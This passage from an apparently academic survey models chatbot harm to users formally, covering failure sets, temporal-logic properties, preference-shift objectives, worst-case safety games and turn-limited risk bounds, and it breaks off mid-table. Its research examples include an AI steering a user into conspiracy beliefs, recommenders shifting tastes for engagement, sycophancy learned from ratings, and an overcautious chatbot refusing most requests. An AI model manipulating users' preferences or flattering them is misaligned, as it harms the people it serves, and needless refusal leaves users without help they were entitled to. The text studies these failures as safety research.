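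### What each source can estimate

Replacing the invented numbers in the first section's three-state example requires the probability of each next state after each AI action. Chat logs can provide these probabilities only for actions that chatbots took, and even those may be misleading about an action's effect. If chatbots mainly redirect users who already seem unwell, harm will follow redirection more often than other actions in the logs, even if redirecting helps. Mehta and colleagues' model does not estimate the effect of refusals or corrections, so it provides no numbers for the "redirect" rows.

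A randomised trial avoids this bias, but it estimates average effects. A six-point average rise in sadness could mean that everyone became six points sadder, or that one person in ten became 60 points sadder and the rest did not change. The chance of someone reaching a harmful state could be very different in these two cases. A trial that protects its participants will also produce few observations of serious harm.

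Simulated users can supply numbers for every row, including the dangerous ones, but those numbers describe the simulator's behaviour. Researchers could check that behaviour against the trial by exposing simulated users to the same five doses for 20 sessions and seeing whether attachment peaks at +0.5 and the appeal of a warm chatbot fades, as it did with people. A simulator that fails this test should not be used to predict the effects of warmth. One that passes would still need a separate check for people prone to delusions, because the trial's participants represented the general population.

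## Defining which states and trajectories count as harm

A user-response model can predict that someone will become more attached, more certain or sadder, but people have to decide which of these changes are harmful and write that decision in a form a program can check.

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's *values* from their *needs*. Values are goals that an AI should satisfy as far as it can and may trade off against one another, while needs are constraints that it must always satisfy. Suppose a chatbot gains 0.1 points for leaving a safety warning out of a recipe, because users prefer short replies, and loses 1,000 points if a user is injured. If the missing warning causes one injury in 20,000 conversations, the expected loss is only 0.05 points, so a chatbot that maximises its score leaves the warning out. If avoiding injury is instead a constraint, the chatbot can't trade an injury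 for any amount of user satisfaction.

Hard constraints are practical only if the list of needs is short. A chatbot barred from every reply that might annoy someone could say almost nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac's examples of failure include social ostracism and psychological harm as well as injury and financial ruin. Psychological harm comes in degrees, so the modeller has to choose how severe it must be to count as failure.

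### True and inferred failure sets

The *true failure set*, F\*, contains every combination of world state s and user state zᴴ that violates a critical need. Bajcsy and Fisac call it "privileged" because the AI usually can't observe these states. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that writes a racist microaggression may not detect how the message affects the user.

The safety requirement therefore applies to the AI's own internal state, zᴬᴵ, which must never enter the *inferred failure set*, Fᴬᴵ. This set contains every internal state from which the AI infers that a failure may have occurred.

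The word "may" makes this requirement cautious. Suppose a metal bowl in a microwave counts as a failure. When the child in the popcorn conversation types "Done", the chatbot's internal state records only that a bowl of unknown material is in the microwave. Since the bowl may be metal, this internal state belongs in Fᴬᴵ, and the chatbot can avoid it only by bringing up the bowl's material earlier. If an AI applies this rule without error and its set of possible states always includes the true one, it will avoid the true failure set whenever it avoids the inferred one.

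Both conditions can fail. A chatbot that doesn't account for a metal bowl stays outside Fᴬᴵ even while the bowl sparks. A chatbot can also have the relevant facts but misjudge them, as when it has the exact text of its remark to a minority user but doesn't classify the remark as hurtful. An inferred failure set can also be too large, so that the AI asks needless questions or withholds harmless help.

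Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources from which an AI could learn what counts as failure:

| Source | Whose need | How the AI learns of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Designers state it | No dangerous or illegal replies |
| Common sense | Everyone's | The AI infers it from general knowledge | Not being electrocuted |
| Direct feedback | One person's | The person states it | Avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction |
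| Need reading | One person's | The AI infers it from the person's behaviour | Avoiding a topic linked to an undisclosed trauma |

The inferred failure set can change during a conversation because of the two individual sources. If a user with a peanut allergy is about to follow a peanut recipe, the danger exists from the start, but the chatbot may recognise it only after the user mentions the allergy. Need reading could reveal some needs that users never mention, but a mistaken reading could lead the chatbot to avoid a subject the user wants to discuss.

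### Three properties in temporal logic

The basic operators of temporal logic are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). One common version adds A ("on every path") and E ("on some path"), where a path is a trajectory that the system could follow. With the AI's policy fixed, three useful requirements are:

| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite transcript refute it? | Can a finite transcript confirm it? |
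|---|---|---|---|
| Never reach harm | AG ¬harm | Yes | No |
| Avoid harm for the next L turns | AG≤L ¬harm | Yes | Only for that conversation |
| Always keep a route back to ordinary use | AG EF ordinary | Not without a model | No |

In the three-state example from the first section, if a user starts in ordinary use, the second requirement holds for L = 1 but fails for L = 2, whatever the AI does. The first requirement therefore fails too. The third also fails, because users never leave the harm state.

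A system can meet the first requirement but fail the third. This would happen if reliance never led to harm but could become a permanent dependence that the modeller had not classed as harmful. Some users would then have no route back. Even when a route back exists, it may be of little use. A user with a 0.001 chance of returning on each turn satisfies the third requirement but needs 1,000 turns on average to return.

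In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) apply this kind of logic to systems in which AI agents divide up a task. One of their 30 properties is that the system can always reach a state in which it replies to the user. They write this as EF reply, which requires only that a reply be reachable from the starting state. Requiring that a reply also be reachable from every later state would take the formula AG EF reply.

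A requirement's form determines whether a transcript can refute it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) characterises safety properties as those whose violations can always be detected from a finite part of the trajectory. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a beginning that violates the property however it continues a *bad prefix*. Any conversation that has reached harm is a bad prefix for "never reach harm". Harm may still come later in a conversation that has not reached it, so a monitor for such a property can report only a violation or an inconclusive result (*Towards Partial Monitoring*, 2021).

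If the requirement covers only L turns, an observer can confirm that a conversation has met it once L turns pass without harm, although other conversations with the same chatbot may not meet it.

The requirement that users have a route back from reliance to ordinary use is different because it concerns what could have happened. A user who has spent 500 turns in reliance may have been able to return on any of them. A transcript can refute the requirement only if it shows the user in a state that, according to a model, has no route back. To get a requirement that transcripts alone can refute, a modeller could require users to return to ordinary use within 20 turns of entering reliance. This is stricter because users must actually return.

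Some harms depend on how often something happens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which converts a conversation's messages into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules about the past. This kind of logic has no arithmetic, so a rule such as "agree in at most 40 of the last 50 replies" is awkward to express. *SoK* recommends expressing limits on rates in richer languages that support counting.

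Other harms depend on the order or duration of events. Twenty consecutive turns in reliance might count as harm even if one turn does not. Adding a count of consecutive reliance turns to the state lets an ordinary failure set capture this harm. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for rewards, showing that an ordinary MDP can represent any way of scoring trajectories if the state stores the whole history.

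### When the AI changes the user's preferences

The models so far judge outcomes by a fixed standard, but Carroll and colleagues study AI that can change the preferences by which a person judges it. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) is an MDP in which the person's cognitive state θ changes along with the world state s. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score a person in that cognitive state would assign when the AI's action a moves the world from s to s′.

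A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

The case of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is ambiguous in this way. Besides his scores for exposure (−100 at first, 100 once converted), the full example includes scores for inaction, which are 10 at first and −100 once converted. Inaction also restores his original preferences. Over five turns, starting with his original preferences, the totals are:

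| Preferences that judge each turn | AI never exposes Bob | AI always exposes Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 50 | −500 |
| A conspiracy theorist's preferences | −500 | 500 |
| Those Bob has on that turn | 50 | 300 |
| Those Bob has at the end | 50 | 500 |

An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction across turns would leave him alone if the interaction lasted two turns, because exposure would give a total of 0 and inaction would give 20. Over three turns, exposure would give 100 and inaction 30, so the AI would convert him.

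Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or rule out almost everything:

| Objective | How it judges the AI | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences on each turn | Converts Bob if there are at least three turns |
| Final reward | By the preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one turn |
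| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Can lead someone into a life they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one turn ahead | Chooses clickbait that later disappoints users |
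| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the failure of natural shifts. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Without the AI, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. If the AI motivates him, he becomes a poet and hates it. Both his initial preferences and those he would have had without the AI favour encouraging him to become a poet.

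Two of these objectives resemble common training methods. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles maximising final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or missing information may already have influenced them. This is one explanation for sycophancy. Personalisation doesn't remove the problem because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, a personalised assistant still targets the preferences it currently infers.

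Carroll and colleagues argue that no ninth objective based only on a DR-MDP's structure could get every case right. They describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she has energy. Diana's case has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Bob's, so any objective based only on that structure must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case.

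They acknowledge that this argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. A richer model could record why the preferences changed, although getting all the relevant information from people would be hard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements change over time. Whether an AI should follow such a change depends on the mechanism behind it, which data on people's choices alone may not reveal.

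Another objection is that Bob's scores are wrong. If he dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first exposure low enough to outweigh all later gains. But as a conspiracy theorist he could raise his scores in response, and the adjustments would never end. Adding up the scores of a person's different selves assumes that they share a common scale.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how preferences develop by whether the changes are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These criteria fit the intuition that Bob and Diana differ, but a formal model would still need a test for each of them. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish momentary wants from goals, identity and lasting values, so a test would have to specify which of these it measures. Diana's wish to be left alone may change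 within minutes while her wish to be healthy stays the same.

### Penalising preference shifts

An AI could avoid some of these harms without a complete theory of good preferences if it stayed close to changes that seem safe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and those the user would develop with random recommendations, which they call *natural* preferences. Their recommender maximises:

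engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

All three terms score the items that the user chooses, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference points count. In simulations with equal weights, the average totals were:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
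| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead moved users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender was maximising the scores in the last two columns, so their improvement is unsurprising. It shows that the method can control the shifts it measures, but not that users would be better off.

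The simulation above gave the recommender access to the users' true dynamics. In a more realistic test, the recommender trained on a user model learned from simulated slates and choices. The penalised version still did far better, with the three scores summing to 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised version. However, the team had designed the simulated users so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating them, and real preferences may change in more complicated ways.

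With equal weights, the same objective would protect Bob. Over five turns, constant exposure scores 300 − 500 − 500 = −700, while inaction scores 50 + 50 + 50 = 150. But Diana's numbers are identical, so her trainer would never nudge her. The penalty applies to unfamiliar changes, including good ones. It also needs a reference point, and random replies don't represent life without a chatbot in the way that random articles may reasonably represent a feed without a recommender.

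### Removing the incentive to manipulate

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the AI's incentive to change preferences instead of penalising the change. They call part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate on purpose. A *path-specific objective* rewards the AI for the effects of its actions, except effects that occur through the delicate part.

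In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates each plan as if the person stayed where they were. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent can still take the short way.

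Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, that is, unlikely to be harmed by unintended side effects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face many competing influences. Beliefs may be less stable in a long private conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a chatbot that invented data at random caused some delusional spirals. A chatbot that agrees with people only to win immediate approval would likewise have no incentive to change their beliefs,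 but could still change them.

The method is also hard to apply because the designer needs a causal model of the interaction, a way to observe the user's psychological state, and a moral judgement about which parts are delicate. Experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects that extend over several turns. Estimating them requires a simulator or further assumptions, so the result again depends on the user-response model.

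### Similar words, different inner states

All of these definitions refer to the user's internal state, but a chatbot mostly receives text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues from clinical experience that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things when one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt. Patients at the highest risk sometimes say the least, and others whose thoughts seem detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone.

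Inferring the failure set from text alone limits its accuracy. If two users produce the same transcript but only one is being harmed, the chatbot's internal state is the same for both, so the AI will be wrong about one of them whether or not Fᴬᴵ includes that state. A better language model can't remove this error, because the transcript lacks the information that distinguishes the two users.

Some harms may leave no trace in the text. Morrin and colleagues mention lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, all of which can occur without an overtly unsafe reply. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue when a user mentions suicide also produces no dangerous text, but research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that sudden disengagement can do harm. Morrin and colleagues say that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Still, it is a reason to doubt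 that inaction is a neutral baseline, an assumption behind several of the objectives for changing preferences.

Some researchers recommend following the whole conversation and assessing the user as well as the text. After a short exchange, a study could ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. It could then record how they sleep that night and what they do afterwards. For serious harm, Morrin and colleagues propose that consenting patients donate transcripts, which researchers would link to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records.

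## Keeping out of harm under worst-case user behaviour

After choosing a failure set, a modeller needs to find out whether the AI can stay out of it. This depends partly on the user, whose actions the AI can't control and often can't predict. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat the interaction as a game between the AI and an imagined adversary. The AI chooses replies that keep the system as far from the failure set as possible, while the adversary chooses the most damaging user actions that the behavioural assumption allows. Real users rarely behave like this, but an AI that can avoid harm against the adversary can also avoid it with any user who stays within the assumption.

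Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, trace this approach to Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs showed that one can ask how close a pursuer gets to an evader instead of whether the pursuer catches it. The distance also determines whether capture occurs, because capture means that the distance has fallen below some limit. In the safety game, the corresponding distance is between the current state and the failure set.

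### The margin, the value and the safe set

The *safety margin* ℓ(z) measures this distance for the AI's internal state z. It is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Bajcsy and Fisac co-wrote, gives the simple example of a shopping assistant that has to keep a cart within budget. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total, so a $50 budget and $42 of goods leave a margin of $8. Psychological harm has no such natural unit, so the modeller has to invent a scale or learn one from data.

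The margin describes only the present. The *value function* V describes the closest the system will come to failure if both sides play as well as possible:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over user policies, min over all turns t of ℓ(z at turn t)

A value of 2 means the AI can guarantee a margin of at least 2 on every future turn. A negative value means the adversary can force a failure whatever the AI does. The *safe set* contains every state whose value is zero or more. A car speeding towards stopped traffic has a positive margin until it hits something, but its value becomes negative as soon as it is too late to brake.

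To calculate the value, Bajcsy and Fisac use an equation that looks one turn ahead:

V(z) = max over aᴬᴵ, min over aᴴ, of min{ℓ(z), E[V(z(next))]}

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ(z) | The margin now |
| z(next) | The AI's internal state after its reply, the user's action and the AI's next observation |
| E[V(z(next))] | The value of that state, averaged over what the AI might observe |
| min{…} | The smaller of the present margin and the future value |
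| min over aᴴ | The adversary picks the allowed user action that makes this number smallest, given the AI's reply |
| max over aᴬᴵ | The AI picks the reply that leaves the largest number after the adversary's choice |

Suppose the margin is 3 when the child asks how to make popcorn. If the chatbot just says "a bowl", in the worst case the child chooses a metal one, and the next value is −1. If the chatbot specifies a microwave-safe bowl, and we assume the child follows explicit instructions, the worst next value is 2. The first reply is worth min{3, −1} = −1 and the second min{3, 2} = 2. The current value is the larger of these, 2, so the chatbot should mention the type of bowl.

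The equation has more than one solution. If no margin is below −5, setting V to −5 everywhere also satisfies it, although this would mean that harm can't be avoided from any state. The correct value function is the largest solution. In a finite model, a program can find it by starting with V = ℓ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each application extends the analysis by one turn.

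### Removing the unsafe states

If the model has finitely many states and the modeller only needs to know which ones are safe, a simpler procedure does the same job without margins:

1. Start with all states outside the failure set.
2. Keep a state only if the AI has at least one reply after which every allowed user response leads to a state still in the set. Remove the others.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

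This is a standard method for games between a controller and its environment, and *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) describes the same step in those terms. *GenSys* (2021) proves that the final set contains all the safe states and no others. From any state that remains, the AI has a reply that keeps the system in the set on this and every later turn. From any removed state, the adversary can answer every reply by moving to harm or to a state removed earlier, so it reaches harm after finitely many turns.

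In a finite model, the loop must end because each pass except the last removes at least one state. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), an efficient version takes time proportional to the number of transitions. State explosion is therefore a bigger obstacle than the procedure.

If we ignore the probabilities in the three-state example from the first section, only the possible moves matter. A user in ordinary use can stay there or move to reliance after either reply. A user in reliance can move to any of the three states after either reply. The procedure starts with ordinary use and reliance. The first pass removes reliance, because harm can follow both replies. The second removes ordinary use, because both replies can lead to reliance, so no safe states remain.

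Redirecting a user in reliance carries a 5% chance of harm, compared with 20% for agreeing, but this difference has no effect on the result. The result would be the same if the 5% were one in a billion. A behavioural assumption can change it by ruling out a move altogether:

| Behavioural assumption | Safe states | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Every move in the table is possible | None | No policy guarantees safety |
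| Redirecting a user in reliance never leads directly to harm | Ordinary use and reliance | Redirect whenever the user is in reliance |
| Redirecting a user in ordinary use never leads to reliance | Ordinary use | Redirect on every turn |

Under the second assumption, the guarantee covers conversations of any length, and the AI can agree freely with users in ordinary use. But the guarantee depends entirely on changing one number in the table from 0.05 to 0. If the true number is 0.05, a user who talks to this AI indefinitely will come to harm with probability 1.

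The calculation also assumes that the AI can observe the user's state. If it can't, the modeller can apply the procedure to sets of possible states. Suppose the AI knows the user starts in ordinary use but learns nothing about the user's state from later messages. After the AI's first reply, the user may be in reliance. Even under the second assumption, the AI then has to redirect on every remaining turn, because agreeing might lead to harm. To be more useful without losing the guarantee, it needs a reliable way to rule out reliance.

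### Choosing the behavioural assumption

In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, the allowable user actions can range from everything a user could do to only sensible actions. Engineers set similar limits when they analyse collision avoidance between aircraft, for example on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Those limits come largely from physics and engineering, but there is no comparable basis for deciding which of a chatbot user's actions the analysis can exclude.

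Allowing more user actions can never make the safe set larger, because it only gives the adversary more options. If the model allows every action, the child can microwave a metal bowl after a clear warning, or without asking the chatbot at all, so neither replying nor staying silent can guarantee safety. Robotics researchers call a milder version of this the *freezing robot* problem, in which a robot barely moves because it can't rule out a collision. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that took the next exit because they couldn't find a guaranteed safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A similarly cautious chatbot would refuse most requests, which may also harm some users, as Morrin and colleagues' concern about sudden disengagement suggests.

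Narrow limits on the user behaviour considered make the AI more useful but can exclude the people most at risk. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding harmful actions whose consequences the user knows, which is reasonable for putting metal in a microwave. But a suicidal person may fully understand the consequences of an action, and someone who depends on a chatbot may know that the habit is hurting them. A chatbot could therefore pass a safety analysis that leaves these people out.

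Assuming that users follow good advice creates a similar problem. Pandya and colleagues tested an AI that advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. They gave the adviser the correct steering action at every step, so it only had to put that action into words. Even so, 15.1% of drives failed with an ordinary simulated driver, and 46.5% failed with one who listened only to advice that seemed urgent.

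A modeller could also try to learn the limits from data. Bajcsy and Fisac propose asking a language model for diverse examples of how a user might respond. But even if the language model imitated people perfectly, an action that one user in 1,000 would take would be missing from about 90% of batches of 100 examples. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones.

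Bajcsy and Fisac hope that worst-case analysis will serve under-represented users better than methods based on typical behaviour, because it treats likely and unlikely actions alike. This is an advantage only for actions that the modeller has included.

Another option is to adjust the limits to each person. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) detects whether a person is leading or following a robot and narrows the range of movements it assumes the person might make. Hsu and colleagues warn that such methods usually can't guarantee safety for all time without further assumptions about people. For example, a user who has followed a chatbot's advice for a month may still ignore it later.

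Picano and Niyato replace the adversary with three candidate models of the user, whose parameters lie within 25% of the estimates for that user's profile. Each model treats the user's responses as random rather than as the most damaging possible. A planned sequence of replies must keep the probability of harm below a limit under the least favourable of the three models. This allows for some error in estimating how susceptible a user is, but the guarantee covers only the three models, not every user within the 25% range.

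Their simulations also show what caution can cost. They gave each type of reply a usefulness score, from 0.25 for redirecting the user to other people to 1 for reinforcing companionship. With redirection at full strength, the results were:

| How the AI chooses replies | Average usefulness | Conversations that reached harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most useful reply | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Picano and Niyato's method, planning two turns ahead with a 5% risk limit | 0.67 | 2.7% |
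| Always the safest plan | About 0.25 | None observed |

Under Picano and Niyato's method, 5.1% of turns had no reply that met the risk limit. They say data collected from real users over time are still needed to establish how well the simulated users represent people.

A modeller can also start from the guarantee and work out which assumptions about users would secure it. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) presents algorithms that derive assumptions about the environment from the game. In the three-state example, it is enough to assume that redirecting a user in reliance never leads directly to harm. Researchers can test this assumption with real people, but no trial can prove that it always holds. If none of 1,000 redirected users came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

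Hsu and colleagues expect both regulators and engineers to prioritise deciding which assumptions are acceptable. For chatbots, this would mean deciding openly which users a guarantee covers.

### Averages in a worst-case equation

Bajcsy and Fisac's equation doesn't quite match their definition of safety. The definition requires the AI to stay out of the failure set in every case, but the equation averages over what the AI might observe.

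Suppose the only bowl in the kitchen is equally likely to be glass or metal, and the chatbot's camera shows which it is only once the microwave is running. The current margin is 3. If the chatbot tells the child to microwave the bowl, the next value is +3 if the bowl is glass and −1 if it is metal and already sparking. The average is +1, so the instruction counts as safe under the equation, even though it causes a failure half the time. The adversary doesn't prevent this error, because it controls the user's actions but not what the camera shows.

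The average also makes the result depend on the arbitrary scale of the margins, even though only a margin's sign determines whether a state counts as a failure. If the modeller had scored the glass bowl +0.5 instead of +3, the average would be −0.25 and the same instruction would count as unsafe. When every margin is zero or more, the average is too, so averaging can err only by making an unsafe state look safe.

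The most direct repair is to replace the average with a minimum over every observation the AI considers possible:

V(z) = max over aᴬᴵ, min over aᴴ, min over oᴬᴵ, of min{ℓ(z), V(z(next))}

The instruction to microwave the unknown bowl then has a value of −1. Hsu and colleagues' general definition already gives the adversary control over a single *disturbance*, which covers both how the system changes and what the sensors report, and it requires safety for every disturbance the model allows. This demands more caution, since even a very unlikely observation can make a reply unsafe.

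Another repair is to keep the average but change what it measures. If a trajectory scores 1 when it avoids failure throughout and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability of staying safe, which is 0.5 for the bowl. The guarantee then limits the probability of harm. This limit should cover the whole conversation, because a limit that applies separately to each moment is weaker, as *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. If every turn is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 100 turns are all safe is 37%.

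*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead reduces the margin to allow for errors in the system's estimate of the true state. If the method's assumptions hold, the true state stays safe for a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α.

The 2025 follow-up by Pandya and colleagues moves further from the worst case by removing the adversary and averaging over both the next state of the world and the AI's observations. According to a footnote, an AI unsure which of several world states is real would need to keep all of them out of the failure set, which corresponds to the worst-case version of the value function.

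### Learned value functions

Calculating the value function exactly is rarely possible for a realistic system. Hsu and colleagues say that the standard numerical method can handle at most about six continuous variables, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, six variables need 10¹² points and seven need 10¹⁴. In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, the language model's representation of the scene contains almost 379,000 numbers (370 × 1,024), so Pandya and colleagues trained a language model to approximate the value function.

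This changes the equation as well as how accurately the program solves it. Standard learning methods need an equation that pulls every initial guess towards a single solution, which the original equation does not do. Pandya and colleagues add a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. If Q(z, a) is the value of giving reply a in state z, and ℓ(next) is the margin after that reply, their equation is:

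Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(next) + γ min{ℓ(next), best Q in the next state}

The first term rules out false solutions such as −5 everywhere, but it also gives less weight to distant harm. Suppose harm is certain to occur n turns after a reply, and the margin is +1 until then and −1 afterwards. The reply's value is 1 − 2γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when n is 70 or more, so a reply counts as safe even if harm is certain 70 turns later. Raising γ to 0.999 raises that threshold to 694 turns but tends to slow learning.

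The trained model also makes mistakes. In the driving test, its value function approved 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy would keep the car safe, but also 44% of those from which recovery would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the model overestimates its ability to recover.

When training includes an adversary, the estimated value tends to be too low if the learned AI policy is worse than the best one, and the system is then more cautious than necessary. A weak adversary misses some of the most damaging user actions, so the estimate tends to be too high. If the AI always wins in training, the reason may be only that the adversary did not learn to attack well.

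A learned value function can also fail if the AI's internal state lacks the features that determine safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) notes that methods of this kind assume those features are present. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a language model's internal states towards a learned safe set, explicitly offers no worst-case guarantee. Its training data cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, and an internal state that looks safe can still produce unsafe text.

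Hsu and colleagues say that safety filters based on neural estimates of value provide no guarantees by themselves. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest adding statistical methods that limit how often the learned parts are wrong. They expect AI systems to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which could still allow rare but catastrophic failures even when every user behaves within the assumed limits.

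## Bounding the probability of harm over a limited number of turns

The worst-case analysis found no safe states in the three-state example because it treats a small chance of harm like a certainty. A modeller with probability estimates can set a less strict requirement, such as keeping the probability of harm within three turns below 1%.

### Working backwards from the last turn

Let hₖ(s) be the probability that a user who is now in state s comes to harm within k turns. With no turns left, it is 1 in the harm state and 0 in the other two. Each additional turn takes one application of this equation, in which a is the AI's reply in state s:

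hₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × hₖ₋₁(s′)

This method is called *backward recursion* because it starts from the last turn. Suppose the AI always agrees. With one turn left, a user in reliance has a 0.20 chance of harm and a user in ordinary use has none. With two turns left, the chance for a user in ordinary use is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the chance for a user in reliance is 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.34. With three turns left, the chance for a user in ordinary use is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.10.

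| Turns left | Always agree, from ordinary use | Always agree, from reliance | Always redirect, from ordinary use | Always redirect, from reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% | 0.25% | 7.75% |
| 3 | 10% | 44.2% | 0.625% | 9.36% |

To find the best policy, a program compares the possible replies in each state at each turn and keeps the smallest probability of harm. In this example, redirecting is always best and gives a three-turn risk of 0.625% starting from ordinary use. No policy has a risk above 10%. An AI that agrees with users in ordinary use and redirects those in reliance has a risk of 2.35%.

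The 1% limit would be hard to check by simulation. Among 1,000 simulated conversations with an AI that always redirects, about six would end in harm, and the estimated probability of harm would typically be off by a quarter of a percentage point.

### When an estimated probability is wrong

The calculation is exact only for the probabilities it is given, which are estimates. If the actual probability that redirecting a user in reliance leads to harm is 0.10 instead of the estimated 0.05, and the chance of staying in reliance is 0.50 instead of 0.55, the three-turn risk of always redirecting rises from 0.625% to 1.225%. An AI that met the 1% limit under the estimated probabilities would then exceed it in use.

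A formula shows how sensitive the result is. Let p be the chance that a redirected user moves from ordinary use to reliance, and q the chance that a redirected user in reliance moves to harm. If the chance of returning from reliance to ordinary use stays at 0.40, the three-turn risk is:

pq(2.6 − p − q)

Harm requires both moves, so the risk is almost proportional to each probability. Doubling p has the same effect as doubling q. If only q is wrong, the risk stays within the limit until q reaches about 0.081. If p and q are both 25% higher than estimated, the risk is 0.97%, which is just within the limit.

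Measuring q this precisely would take a lot of data. If researchers observed 100 redirections of users in reliance and five led to harm, the 95% confidence interval for q would be about 0.016 to 0.113. A cautious modeller would use the top of the interval, much as Volk and colleagues assume the die rolls least favourable to the players in their board game. The three-turn risk would then be 1.4%, so the study could not show that the risk meets a 1% limit, even if every other number in the table were exact.

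### Why a risk limit needs a number of turns

The same recursion gives the risk over longer conversations that start in ordinary use. The last column uses the higher chance of harm after redirection.

| Turns | Always agree | Always redirect | Always redirect, q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 43% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 94% | 13% | 23% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 60% |
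| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Harm is eventually certain under every policy in this model, because a user who has not yet come to harm always has at least a 0.25% chance of doing so within the next two turns. Harm takes 12.5 turns on average if the AI always agrees and 200 if it always redirects, but over an unlimited number of turns the probability of harm is 100% for both policies. A claim that the risk is "below 1%" can therefore be true only if it is limited to a specific number of turns.

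### Five stages and five kinds of reply

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Sampling Safe Futures*, use a time-limited bound of this kind to choose a chatbot's replies to a user who may be growing attached to it. They take their five stages from Maeda and Buening's account of how harm builds up in relationships with chatbots:

| Stage | Name | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
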